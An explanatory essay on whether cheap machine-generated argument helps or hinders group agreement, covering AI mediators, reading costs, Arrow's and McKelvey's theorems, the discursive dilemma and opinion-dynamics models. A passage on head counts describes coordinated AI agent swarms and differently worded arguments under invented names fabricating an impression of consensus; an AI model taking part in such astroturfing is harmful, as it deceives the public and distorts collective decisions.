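# Does abundant machine-generated argument make collective agreement harder to reach?

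## What counts as collective agreement, and what does it cost to reach?

A group reaches collective agreement when its members endorse or accept a common position or decision. Groups from school boards to national regulators try to do this, and most begin by exchanging reasons. Until a few years ago, people had to write those reasons themselves. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now write a fluent argument for nearly any position in seconds and at almost no cost. Machine-generated argument (text that gives reasons for a position, as opposed to a bare vote or signature sent by software) has become abundant, and researchers make opposite predictions about its effects.

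Some expect that if anyone can produce a well-written submission about anything, the people who receive submissions will get more than they can read and will no longer be able to tell who is behind them. Regulators have had trouble with floods of comments for years, and the problem may be spreading. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable observers blamed the public's use of AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests.

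Others expect AI to help people reach agreement. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that the same models can sort and summarise more contributions than any human facilitator could, and so reveal agreement people didn't know they had. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, base their case on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that takes in group members' opinions and drafts a statement meant to win the whole group's endorsement. It produced drafts in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes.

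Both camps could be right, because they often mean different things by "agreement", and they look at different parts of the work when they judge how hard agreement is to reach.

### Four senses of agreement

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, describe a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in far north Australia. Some people put the local community first and wanted to keep the road because they thought it served the community. Others put the rainforest first and wanted to close the road because they thought it harmed the forest. A third group also put the rainforest first but wanted to keep the road because they believed tourists would spread concern for the forest. Agreement about the Track could mean at least four things.

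Agreement could mean that people's opinions move closer together. Researchers measure this by asking everyone for their position before and after discussion. A citizens' jury of twelve considered five options for the Track, ranging from sealing the road to closing it. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted the road closed, which was an option at one end of the range rather than a compromise.

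Members could also endorse a common statement without changing their opinions. Environmentalists in a mediation may sign up to "responsible development" because they expect something worse without a deal. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a harder case, a series of meetings on HIV policy in Colorado. The 60 to 70 participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. Neither side changed its values, but they reached a written agreement that prevention methods should suit a range of moral views. Each side consented to something it disliked: the activists to moral education in schools, and the Christians to sexually explicit material aimed at the gay community.

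Political scientists use the term losers' consent for cases where people who wanted a different outcome still regard the winning one as legitimate. In *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*, Blais, Daoust and colleagues (2025) studied about a hundred residents of Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal, who spent a weekend in June 2023 discussing four possible reforms of local elections, for three hours each, and voted on each one. Compulsory voting failed by 62 to 35, which is far from consensus. Yet on each of the four votes, at least two thirds of the losers said they were very satisfied with how the assembly had run, and there was no detectable relationship between how often people lost and how satisfied they were.

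The result is encouraging but tentative, because satisfaction with a weekend is not quite acceptance of a decision, and the participants had volunteered and knew that the assembly had no mandate. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that acceptance of democratic governments' policy decisions depends mainly on whether people like the outcome, and that procedure can achieve little. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, did find that procedure had some effect. They gave 181 online participants decisions on workplace policies, such as the minimum wage, that went against the participants' stated preferences. Some participants first explored a display that arranged others by their predicted support for the policy and played recordings of the experiences behind their views. They rated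 the decisions as more legitimate than participants who had not seen the display.

Finally, a group can agree on what the dispute is about. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, distinguishes having the same preferences from having the same idea of what is at stake. Everyone might come to see the Track as a question of how much vehicle access to allow, and order the options from a sealed road to a closed one, but still disagree about which is best. List thinks discussion is more likely to produce this kind of agreement than unanimity, because people can accept all the same facts about a new industrial site and still weigh its profits against its damage differently. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, reply that the condition is very demanding and leaves little room for pluralism. On the Track, someone for whom the road was never about access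 would have to give up that view before the discussion of access could start. Dryzek and Niemeyer require only that each side recognise the other's values as legitimate ones to bring to the decision, which is roughly what happened in Colorado.

A change that improves agreement in one of these senses can damage it in another. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users, and compares ten ways of producing a single statement from the agents' opinions. As judged by other language models, the statements that best reflected the agents' views gave a policymaker little to act on, while the most concrete ones lost the agents' support. People may endorse a vague statement and discover only later, when someone has to fill in the details, that they lose out. Fulay and colleagues' display also had mixed effects. Legitimacy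 rose, but meeting opposing views sometimes made the divisions more visible, and people did not become reliably more willing to engage with one another. Conversely, a skilled persuader might narrow the spread of opinion but lose everyone's acceptance once they learn who paid for the persuasion.

### Where the cost falls

Agreement in any of these senses takes work, sometimes a great deal. Tessler and colleagues begin with the American rules for allocating donor kidneys, which experts, patients and advocates spent 20 years reworking through public consultation, to wide praise. The work has five stages: producing arguments, reading them, checking who sent them and whether they are true, combining the views they express, and committing to the result. A language model reduces the work much more at some stages than at others.

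The cost of producing arguments has fallen most steeply. Enríquez and colleagues put the decline in the price of running a model at roughly tenfold a year for work of equal quality. Models can also translate, simplify or summarise an argument, but people who want to read the argument itself read no faster than before and now have more to read. Models that can search the web help people check whether a claim is true, but models make it harder to check who sent it. Enríquez and colleagues take seriously the objection that unlimited synthetic text could leave a community unable to tell its own members' voices from manufactured ones.

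Using AI to combine people's views, as a mediator does, saves a lot of money. Human facilitators do write up the results of citizens' assemblies with 50 to 200 members, but such assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Tessler and colleagues overstate the limits of human mediators a little when they say that they can compete with the Habermas Machine in groups of up to five but could not do the job at all for a hundred opinions.

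AI helps least with commitment, the stage when members vote for the result, sign it or live by it. It may even make this stage harder, because people tend to distrust what an algorithm produces, even when it does better than a person would. Low and colleagues' website lets agents take part in people's place, which is meant to spare them both this stage and the reading. Users can correct anything their agent has said for them, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. It seems likelier that most users never looked at what their agents wrote than that the agents got the rest right, because in one deliberation 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase.

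### A group of one hundred

If each member of a group of 100 writes one argument that takes three minutes to read, reading everyone else's arguments takes each member 297 minutes, or about five hours. If each member writes ten, the reading takes about fifty hours, more than a working week. In general, if *n* members each write *k* arguments that take *t* minutes to read, each member reads for (*n* − 1)*kt* minutes and the group reads for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)*kt* minutes. The group's total reading time therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of members, while the amount written grows only in proportion to that number.

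| Arrangement | Each member reads for | The whole group reads for |
|---|---|---|
| One argument each, everyone reads everything | about 5 hours | 495 hours |
| Ten arguments each, everyone reads everything | about 50 hours | 4,950 hours |
| A mediator returns one three-minute draft | 3 minutes | 5 hours |

Few groups used to be in the middle row, because writing ten arguments is tedious. The effort of writing limited how much people had to read, and language models have removed that limit.

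With a mediator, members have almost nothing to read, however many arguments went in, but they need some reason to trust the draft. Each member can check in a few minutes whether it includes their own view, but not whether the mediator left out someone else's or made one up. Tessler and colleagues count this as a difficulty for any statement that draws on 1,000 opinions. One person could compare the draft with all 100 arguments in five hours, or with 1,000 in fifty. That takes far less time than having every member read them, but it works only if the other 99 trust that person. A spot check is quicker but less reliable. If five of the 100 arguments come from a minority, a random sample of ten will miss all five about 58 per cent of the time.

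AI summaries of a group's opinions may represent minorities less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries by 18 language models and scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary captured each person's opinion. Scores were lower for people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them. The gap reached 0.08 on a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 on one about how AI changes people's lives, whereas splitting the opinions at random produced gaps of at most 0.002. These differences are small on average, the scores came from a trained evaluator that matched human ratings only moderately, and newer models may do better. Still, the shortfall was in the same direction across the models, and someone who read only the summary could not notice it. The summaries also stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions, so a model mediating for a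 much larger group might accept everyone's contribution without making much use of it.

### Arguments and head counts

Reading time matters for arguments because an argument can only persuade people who read it, while a vote counts whether or not anyone reads anything. Suppose the hundred members split 55 to 45, and one person on the smaller side registers eleven invented members. That side now wins 56 to 55, without offering a new argument or giving anyone more to read. If this person instead has a model write eleven good arguments and submits them openly under one name, the count stays at 55 to 45. Everybody else has another half an hour of reading, and some of them may change their minds for good reasons. An identity check keeps out the invented members but doesn't reduce the reading. A cap on submissions per member does reduce it, but anyone who can invent members can get around the cap.

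The awkward case combines the two, with eleven differently worded arguments under eleven names. Identical form letters are easy to spot, but a model can word each one differently. A reader who takes the eleven for independent judgements will give them too much weight. Enríquez and colleagues call this habit correlation neglect and list it among the obstacles to good deliberation. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of coordinated AI agents that infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus in this way. The harm comes from the false impression of how many people hold a view, and it would remain even if every argument were sound.

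More agreement is not always better. The political theorists Iris Marion Young and Chantal Mouffe suspect that appeals to the common good push aside the concerns of weaker groups, and that the resulting consensus hides conflict instead of settling it. Dryzek and Niemeyer try to answer these objections. Fulay and colleagues also worry, on practical grounds, that consensus reached too early can silence disagreement and weaken the decision's legitimacy. The organisers in Longueuil did not pressure anyone to agree and insisted that there were sound reasons for and against every proposal, which may partly explain why losing bothered people so little.

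## Does social choice theory predict that more arguments make group decisions less stable?

Even if a group's members had unlimited time to read every argument and honestly reported how they ranked the options, they might be unable to settle on a decision, because a majority might prefer something else to whatever they chose. This is a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Some political scientists have concluded from the theory that a losing side can break up almost any majority by raising a new issue. If they are right, language models should make decisions less stable, because people can use them to find new issues and produce arguments about them with almost no effort.

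### A majority with no favourite

Imagine three people who must choose between sealing the Bloomfield Track, leaving it as it is and closing it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Seal | Leave | Close |
| Ben | Leave | Close | Seal |
| Cara | Close | Seal | Leave |

Ann wants the best access she can get. Ben likes the road rough and would rather see it closed than sealed, because sealing it would bring coaches. Cara wants the road closed, but thinks that if cars must use it, a sealed surface would at least stop mud washing into the sea. Each ranking makes sense, but every option loses a majority vote to another: Ann and Cara prefer sealing the road to leaving it as it is, Ann and Ben prefer leaving it to closing it, and Ben and Cara prefer closing it to sealing it. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785.

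If the three vote on two options at a time, the outcome depends on the order. If they first vote between sealing and leaving, sealing wins and then loses to closing. If they start with leaving and closing, leaving wins and then loses to sealing. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result. Some voting rules can pick a winner from a cycle, but two of the three people would still prefer another option. The Habermas Machine uses one such rule, the Schulze method, to choose among its drafts.

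Social choice theorists call a decision stable if no majority would vote to replace it. A decision can be stable even if opinions don't converge and the losers don't think the result is legitimate.

### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better than pairwise majority voting. The procedure would take each person's ranking of a fixed set of options, with ties allowed, and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

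- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: it always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

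Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as the Track shows. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking, never produces a cycle but violates the independence condition.

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker took results like this to mean that there is no coherent "will of the people" for a democracy to carry out. But Arrow proved only that no procedure can guarantee a good result for every combination of preferences. He did not show how often the bad combinations occur. His framework also excludes procedures in which people grade the options instead of ranking them.

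The number of arguments plays no part in Arrow's theorem, and the impossibility holds equally for three options or three hundred. The unrestricted domain condition requires a procedure to handle every possible combination of preferences over a given set of options, which isn't always reasonable. Arrow accepted that if people care only about their own consumption, a procedure need not handle preferences for consuming less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of selfish people dividing a pie.

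Even when we know something about people's preferences, we can't always predict a stable decision. Three selfish people dividing a pie by majority vote can keep voting forever, because any two of them can vote to split the third's slice. For a decision to be stable, the preferences must have the right kind of structure. If machine-generated argument makes decisions less stable, it must do so by changing that structure or the options on the ballot.

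### How often cycles occur

Researchers usually estimate how common cycles are by assuming that every ranking is equally likely and that voters choose theirs independently. In simulations with 25 such voters, the share of runs in which no option beat all the others was 8.4 per cent with three options, 24.2 per cent with five and 47.5 per cent with ten.

With very many options, a cycle somewhere among them is nearly certain. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability by splitting *n* randomly ranked options into separate groups of three. With three voters, each group has a one in eighteen chance of forming a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^⌊*n*/3⌋. This bound is 44 per cent for 30 options and 99.7 per cent for 300. But the cycle may be harmless, because it may involve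 only options that would lose anyway.

These figures are less worrying for real groups, because real preferences are more structured than random rankings. In a random electorate, someone who most wants the road sealed is as likely to rank closing it second as leaving it alone. Random rankings also split voters almost evenly on every pair of options, so small chance differences can produce a cycle. In simulations that placed 201 voters and five candidates in a space of two or four dimensions, with voters preferring the candidates closest to them, cycles appeared at most 2 per cent of the time. Among 883 three-way contests extracted from real ranked ballots, 0.7 per cent contained cycles.

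Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17 per cent of non-political polls with at least ten votes, but in only 2.1 per cent of those with at least a hundred.

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie reexamined the historical cases that Riker had presented as cycles and argued that the evidence for nearly all of them was mistaken or too thin. One case was the House of Representatives' handling of the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico. Legislators seldom record a full ranking of the options, so historians have to guess the missing preferences, and a different guess can remove the cycle.

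Mackie's case against Riker is strong for elections and legislatures, where parties and committees usually narrow the choice to a few options before anyone votes. It is weaker for an open consultation where anyone can add machine-drafted proposals.

### Winning by changing the subject

Riker's worry about new issues rests on a 1976 theorem by Richard McKelvey about options that differ in more than one respect. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara now have to set a budget for roads and parks, in thousands of dollars. Ann wants 50 for each, Ben wants 110 for roads and 50 for parks, and Cara wants 50 for roads and 110 for parks. Each prefers whichever budget is closer to their ideal, measured in a straight line on a graph with roads on one axis and parks on the other. They start with 70 for each and vote on a series of replacements.

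| Vote | Current budget (roads, parks) | Replacement | Who votes for the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 70 | 89, 89 | Ben and Cara |
| 2 | 89, 89 | 89, 12 | Ann and Ben |
| 3 | 89, 12 | 12, 12 | Ann and Cara |
| 4 | 12, 12 | 147, 147 | Ben and Cara |

After four majority votes, the three voters have a budget that they all like less than the one they started with. With two or more dimensions and preferences of this kind, a budget that no majority would replace exists only if the voters' ideal budgets happen to balance around it. McKelvey showed that when they don't, some chain of majority votes leads from any budget to any other.

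Riker argued that a side that keeps losing on one dimension can try to win by raising another that splits the majority. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he gave the example of Senator Warren Magnuson, who in 1970 wanted to stop the Pentagon from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa through his home state of Washington. Most senators had little reason to care which state the gas went through, so Magnuson argued that the shipment bypassed the Senate's role in making treaties, and he won the vote.

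Magnuson needed experience and a good understanding of his colleagues to find a wedge issue. A language model can list fifty possible wedge issues in a minute and draft a speech on each for every faction. But the inference that majorities will therefore break up more often has several weak points.

Most arguments don't open a new dimension. A hundred more essays on whether the Track brings in tourists could change minds without changing what the dispute is about. Models also tend to repeat themselves, as the agents on Low and colleagues' website did. A strategist who asks a model for wedge issues will get some, but ordinary contributors who want help with a submission probably won't introduce many.

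People also have to care about the new issue. Magnuson's colleagues already cared about the Senate's powers, so he only had to connect those powers to the gas. A model can suggest such connections, but people have limited time to read them along with everything else. The effort needed to invent issues has fallen much more than the effort needed to get people to take them up.

In McKelvey's theorem, instability arises once a dispute has two dimensions, and nearly every public dispute had at least two long before language models existed. If the theorem described ordinary politics well, decisions would already be chaotic, and adding more dimensions could hardly make them worse. Something the theorem leaves out must be keeping decisions stable.

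Foresight is one such thing. In the budget example, each person voted for tiny improvements without asking what would come next. Ben and Cara would have rejected the first replacement if they had seen where it led. The series of votes also required someone who knew all three voters' ideal budgets and could propose any budget. Language models may make that person's job easier by estimating what each voter wants and searching for the next proposal, but they could also warn the voters where the proposals are leading.

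Procedure is another source of stability. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that legislatures are stable because their rules restrict who may propose what. Each committee has its own subjects, and amendments often have to stick to the matter at hand. If the three people vote on roads and parks separately, the middle position on each is 50, and nobody can overturn that result by changing one item at a time. But the rule can also block changes that a majority wants. Ben and Cara would both prefer to spend 80 on each, but they may not propose both changes together.

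Riker replied that majorities also choose the rules, so losers can fight over the rules instead. They can, but many bodies make their rules harder to change than their policies, which slows that fight. By Shepsle's argument, a legislature with strict limits on amendments is better protected from easily raised new issues than an online forum where anyone can reopen any question.

### When majorities accept the reasons but reject the conclusion

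More argument might cause a different problem if a group wants to agree on its reasons as well as its decision. Suppose the three people think the Track should close if and only if it harms the forest and the forest matters more than access.

| | The road harms the forest | The forest matters more than access | Close the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
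| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's judgements are consistent, yet a majority accepts each reason for closing the road and a majority votes to keep it open. Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved a theorem, similar to Arrow's, about groups that must judge two propositions and also whether both are true. No procedure for such a group can at once accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat all members alike, apply the same rule to every proposition and always return a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

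Extra reasons can make the dilemma more likely. Suppose 80 per cent of a large group accept each reason, and accepting one reason doesn't affect the chance of accepting another. If the conclusion needs two reasons, 64 per cent accept both. With three reasons the share falls to 51 per cent, and with four to 41 per cent, so the group rejects the conclusion even though 80 per cent accept each reason. If instead any one reason is enough, and 20 per cent accept each of four reasons, 59 per cent accept at least one. A majority then supports the conclusion even though 80 per cent reject each reason.

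The effect depends partly on whether the additional arguments introduce new reasons. Ten arguments that the road harms the forest are evidence for a reason already in the table, so they don't add a column. Even new reasons cause less trouble when the same people tend to accept all of them. A group can also decide in advance whether to vote on the reasons or only on the conclusion. Ottonelli and Porello point out that feminists and liberals with very different ideas of equality have supported gender quotas in many countries. They might never have got to the quotas if they had first tried to settle what equality means. The dilemma is more serious for a court or regulator that has to publish its reasoning, and for an AI mediator that puts every popular reason into a single statement.

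### Can discussion put the options in order?

Duncan Black found in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be put in one order, the same for everyone, so that each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. People can still disagree completely about which option is best.

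On the Track, the natural ordering runs from sealing the road, through leaving it alone, to closing it. Ann and Ben fit this ordering, but Cara doesn't, because she puts the middle option last. If she had never thought about the mud, she would probably have ranked leaving the road alone second, and it would have won. Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no other ordering would help. Every option in Condorcet's cycle is somebody's last choice, and in a single-peaked group the middle of three options can't be anyone's last choice. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) describes results that guarantee a majority winner for structures looser than a line, including options that branch like a tree.

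John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that discussion can produce this kind of order. People arguing about energy may realise that the main trade-off is between cost and pollution. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Each person then picks a favourite point on that scale and ranks the other options by their distance from it. If Dryzek and List are right, a good argument can make a decision more stable even if it persuades no one to change sides.

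In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested the idea on nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a set of questions, receives balanced briefing materials and spends a weekend in moderated discussion and putting questions to experts. Participants then answer the original questions again. In these polls, they ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, mostly about electricity supply in Texas. For each issue, the researchers found the ordering of the options on which the most participants had single-peaked preferences, and calculated the share who did. They also simulated a million small electorates and found that a higher share made a clear majority winner more likely.

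The average share rose by 0.101, or about ten percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, where the average rise was 0.134. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. On the three issues already debated at length (New Haven's airport, an Australian republic and the British monarchy), the average change was −0.006. Participants' first choices became more scattered on nine of the thirteen issues, so they did not simply converge on one answer.

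The discussions themselves seem to have caused the change. In New Haven, half the participants discussed tax sharing first and the other half discussed the airport first. In both groups, most or all of the rise on tax sharing came during the part of the weekend when they were discussing it. Learning mattered too, as the share rose by 0.147 on average among people who scored well on a factual quiz at the end, against 0.052 among the rest. On the three prominent issues, it fell by 0.106 among those who scored badly.

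These effects are sizeable, but the polls took place under favourable conditions. On all thirteen issues, some option already beat or tied with every other before the weekend began, so the polls could not show whether discussion produces a winner where none exists. The organisers had also written the options in advance. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, object that most policy problems are open-ended and have no limit on possible solutions. Participants also had balanced briefings and trained moderators, which people facing a mass of unfiltered submissions would not have. Riker accepted that a shared view of the political dimension would prevent cycles, but he expected it only on minor issues. List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without being prominent, as electricity supply often is.

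Ottonelli and Porello doubt the explanation more than the measurements. For discussion to work as Dryzek and List describe, people must agree on the facts and on which values matter. In the real dispute, the two groups that put the rainforest first disagreed about whether the road harmed or helped it, so they ordered the options differently. Ottonelli and Porello also fear that forcing a dispute onto one scale turns people who merely see things differently into opponents. Their criticism is compatible with the rise measured in the polls, since preferences can become single-peaked for other reasons, such as people copying the rankings of politicians they like.

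Simulations give a stronger reason for caution. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) modelled people who revise their rankings as they hear other people's. When they were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) replicated some of these results, then introduced a model in which people also discuss where candidates stand on each policy. This extra discussion reduced the number of cycles.

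Stability also depends on who listens to whom. In the simulation in *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), voters responded only to people whose preferences were already close to their own, and cycles became much rarer only when the range of preferences they responded to was neither too narrow nor too wide. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy found in their simulations that anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what people hear first, was often accompanied by preferences closer to a form of single-peakedness that allows ties for first place. A group may therefore reach a stable decision because of how the first speaker framed the question, even if the framing was poor.

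None of these results implies that more arguments alone make group decisions less stable. Cara's single thought about mud was enough to create a cycle. A thousand machine-written essays that all treat the Track as a question of access would take a long time to read, but they would add no options and might even help people see the order in the existing ones.

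## When does exchanging arguments bring people together, and when does it divide them?

A group can reach a decision by majority while its members' opinions stay as far apart as before. Researchers have found that exchanging arguments brings opinions closer under some conditions and pushes them apart under others. Both can happen when everyone argues sincerely and nobody chooses arguments tactically.

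### Why honest people should end up agreeing

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people's estimates of a probability must be equal, so they cannot "agree to disagree", if three conditions hold. First, both must be Bayesians, meaning they hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability when they learn something. Second, they must share a prior, the set of probabilities they would have started from before learning anything. Third, their current estimates must be common knowledge, meaning each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

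Suppose Alice and Bob both think there is a 50 per cent chance that the Bloomfield Track will harm the forest. Each then sees a separate survey that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Alice's survey finds harm, so she raises her estimate to 80 per cent, while Bob's finds none, so he lowers his to 20. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other's survey found, and both return to 50. If both surveys had found harm, Alice and Bob would each have gone from 80 to 94 per cent after talking. So people who already agree can have good reason to become more confident after talking, as long as their evidence is independent. If Alice and Bob had unknowingly read the same survey, the rise to 94 would be a mistake.

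Aumann left open how long the conversation would take. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that it need not be long, though he had at first suspected that it might be absurdly long. Two people can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) two-bit messages. Halving ε quadruples this bound, but the bound doesn't depend on how much the two people know. For *N* people in a network where a message needs at most *d* steps to reach anyone, the bound is of order *Nd*²/(δε²). If everyone talks through a chair, *d* stays fixed as the group grows, so doubling the membership only doubles the bound.

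Reasoning about the messages is harder than exchanging them. Aaronson's method for imitating perfect Bayesians takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is impractical. The form of the messages also matters. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies people who announce which action they think is best instead of a probability, and proves that their exchange can run arbitrarily long even in problems that need little communication.

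Agreeing is also different from being right. If Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and want to know whether the coins match, each will put the chance at 50 per cent. They agree at once, although either could have settled the matter by showing the other a coin. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which people who reach agreement also become accurate. Roughly, each person's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's. The coins fail this condition because seeing one is useless without seeing the other. In cases like this, people need to exchange their reasons as well as their opinions.

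Real conversations are nothing like this. Aaronson imagines that Bob sees a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, while Alice sees a 90 per cent chance. Once Alice has told Bob her estimate, she should expect his next one to be 90 per cent on average. Hardly anyone expects that of a friend. A lack of communication can't explain why real conversations differ, so Aaronson returns to the assumption that people share a prior.

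### When people read the same evidence differently

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that the usual argument that enough shared evidence will eventually outweigh people's prior beliefs depends on people being certain how to interpret the evidence.

Suppose Alice and Bob read an endless series of reports, each finding either that the road harms the forest or that it doesn't. Alice starts with a probability of one third that the road harms the forest, and Bob starts with two thirds. Alice is almost sure the reports are right 70 per cent of the time, and Bob is almost sure they are right 75 per cent of the time, but each allows a tiny chance that the reports are worthless.

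If 70 per cent of the reports find harm, Alice becomes certain of harm. Bob expected either 75 or 25 per cent, and after enough reports he can't attribute the difference to chance. He concludes that the reports are worthless and returns to his original estimate, a two-thirds probability of harm. If 75 per cent find harm, Bob becomes certain and Alice returns to her original one third. If 60 per cent do, both return to their original estimates. Whatever the reports find, the two estimates still differ by at least a third. Before they start reading, each is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

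Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every standard model of learning has this weakness for some vanishingly small amount of doubt. How serious it is depends on how likely people think large surprises are. Disagreement can last if they consider large surprises unlikely but not extremely unlikely, and it disappears if the probability they assign to larger surprises falls as quickly as in a normal distribution. The two people's beliefs also come very close during a long middle period, because a moderate amount of evidence supports only coarse conclusions on which they agree. People in an ordinary dispute, who read dozens of reports rather than millions, may never leave that period. But two people who trust a source to different degrees can learn different amounts from even a single report.

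### Which arguments are new to you?

In the 1970s, the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed a less demanding account called persuasive arguments theory. It treats an opinion as a balance of the arguments a person has in mind. In discussion, people hear arguments they hadn't thought of and move towards the side that supplies more of them.

Suppose there are only eight arguments about the Track, four for closing the road (C1 to C4) and four for keeping it (K1 to K4). Four neighbours each know three of them. A neighbour's opinion score is the number of arguments they know for closing the road minus the number they know for keeping it, divided by the total they know. Scores run from −1 (keep) to +1 (close).

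| | Knows at the start | Opinion at the start | After swapping arguments with a like-minded neighbour | After swapping with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | C1, C2, K1 | +0.33 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Eli | C3, C4, K1 | +0.33 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Fay | K1, K2, C1 | −0.33 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Gus | K3, K4, C1 | −0.33 | −0.60 | 0 |

If Dana talks to Eli, both end up with four arguments for closing and one against, because they already knew the same opposing argument. The same happens in reverse when Fay talks to Gus, and the gap between the camps grows from 0.67 to 1.2. If instead Dana talks to Fay and Eli to Gus, the same people with the same arguments all end up in the middle. If the like-minded pairs later meet and share everything, all four will know all eight arguments and the split will disappear.

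The main rival explanation was social comparison, in which people find out where others in the group stand and shift so as to compare well with them. When most of a group leans one way, both theories predict a move further in that direction. When a group is evenly divided, social comparison implies that the two halves should move apart, while persuasive arguments theory implies that they should move closer together. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Vinokur and Burnstein created evenly divided groups in two experiments with 455 undergraduates, and the halves moved much closer together. The groups also made the usual shift towards an extreme, but it was small by comparison. The gap closed less on popular topics, as one would expect if people had already heard most of the arguments.

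Burnstein and Vinokur held that arguments alone could explain the shifts. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, they defended this against critics who thought that social comparison motivated the shifts and arguments only helped them along. Their claim is doubtful, because Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, found that part of the shift came from people repeating their own views, which adds no arguments. The scoring rule in the table is also too simple. It gives +1 both to someone who knows two arguments for closing the road and none against, and to someone who knows ten for and none against. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that the number of arguments had an effect as well as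 their persuasiveness, and a weighted average leaves out the number.

### Splitting without hostility

Many models of polarisation assume that people shift their opinions away from those of people they dislike or strongly disagree with. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) exposed people to others' opinions under controlled conditions and found no such effect. *Polarization on Social Media* treats the question as open and warns that pairing political opponents for conversation could widen divisions.

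Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, showed that a group can split even if nobody distances themselves from people they disagree with. In their simulations, each person keeps a fixed number of arguments in mind. At each step, one person picks a partner, hears one of the partner's arguments and forgets their own least recent one. People prefer partners who think as they do, a tendency called homophily. In one run, 100 people all began in the middle, each with five arguments for and five against, drawn from thirty on each side. Chance conversations moved some people to each side, and those people then tended to pick partners who agreed with them. After about 30,000 conversations, the population had almost entirely divided into two opposite camps of similar size. If people had averaged their opinions instead of passing on arguments, nobody would have moved, because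 everyone started with the same opinion.

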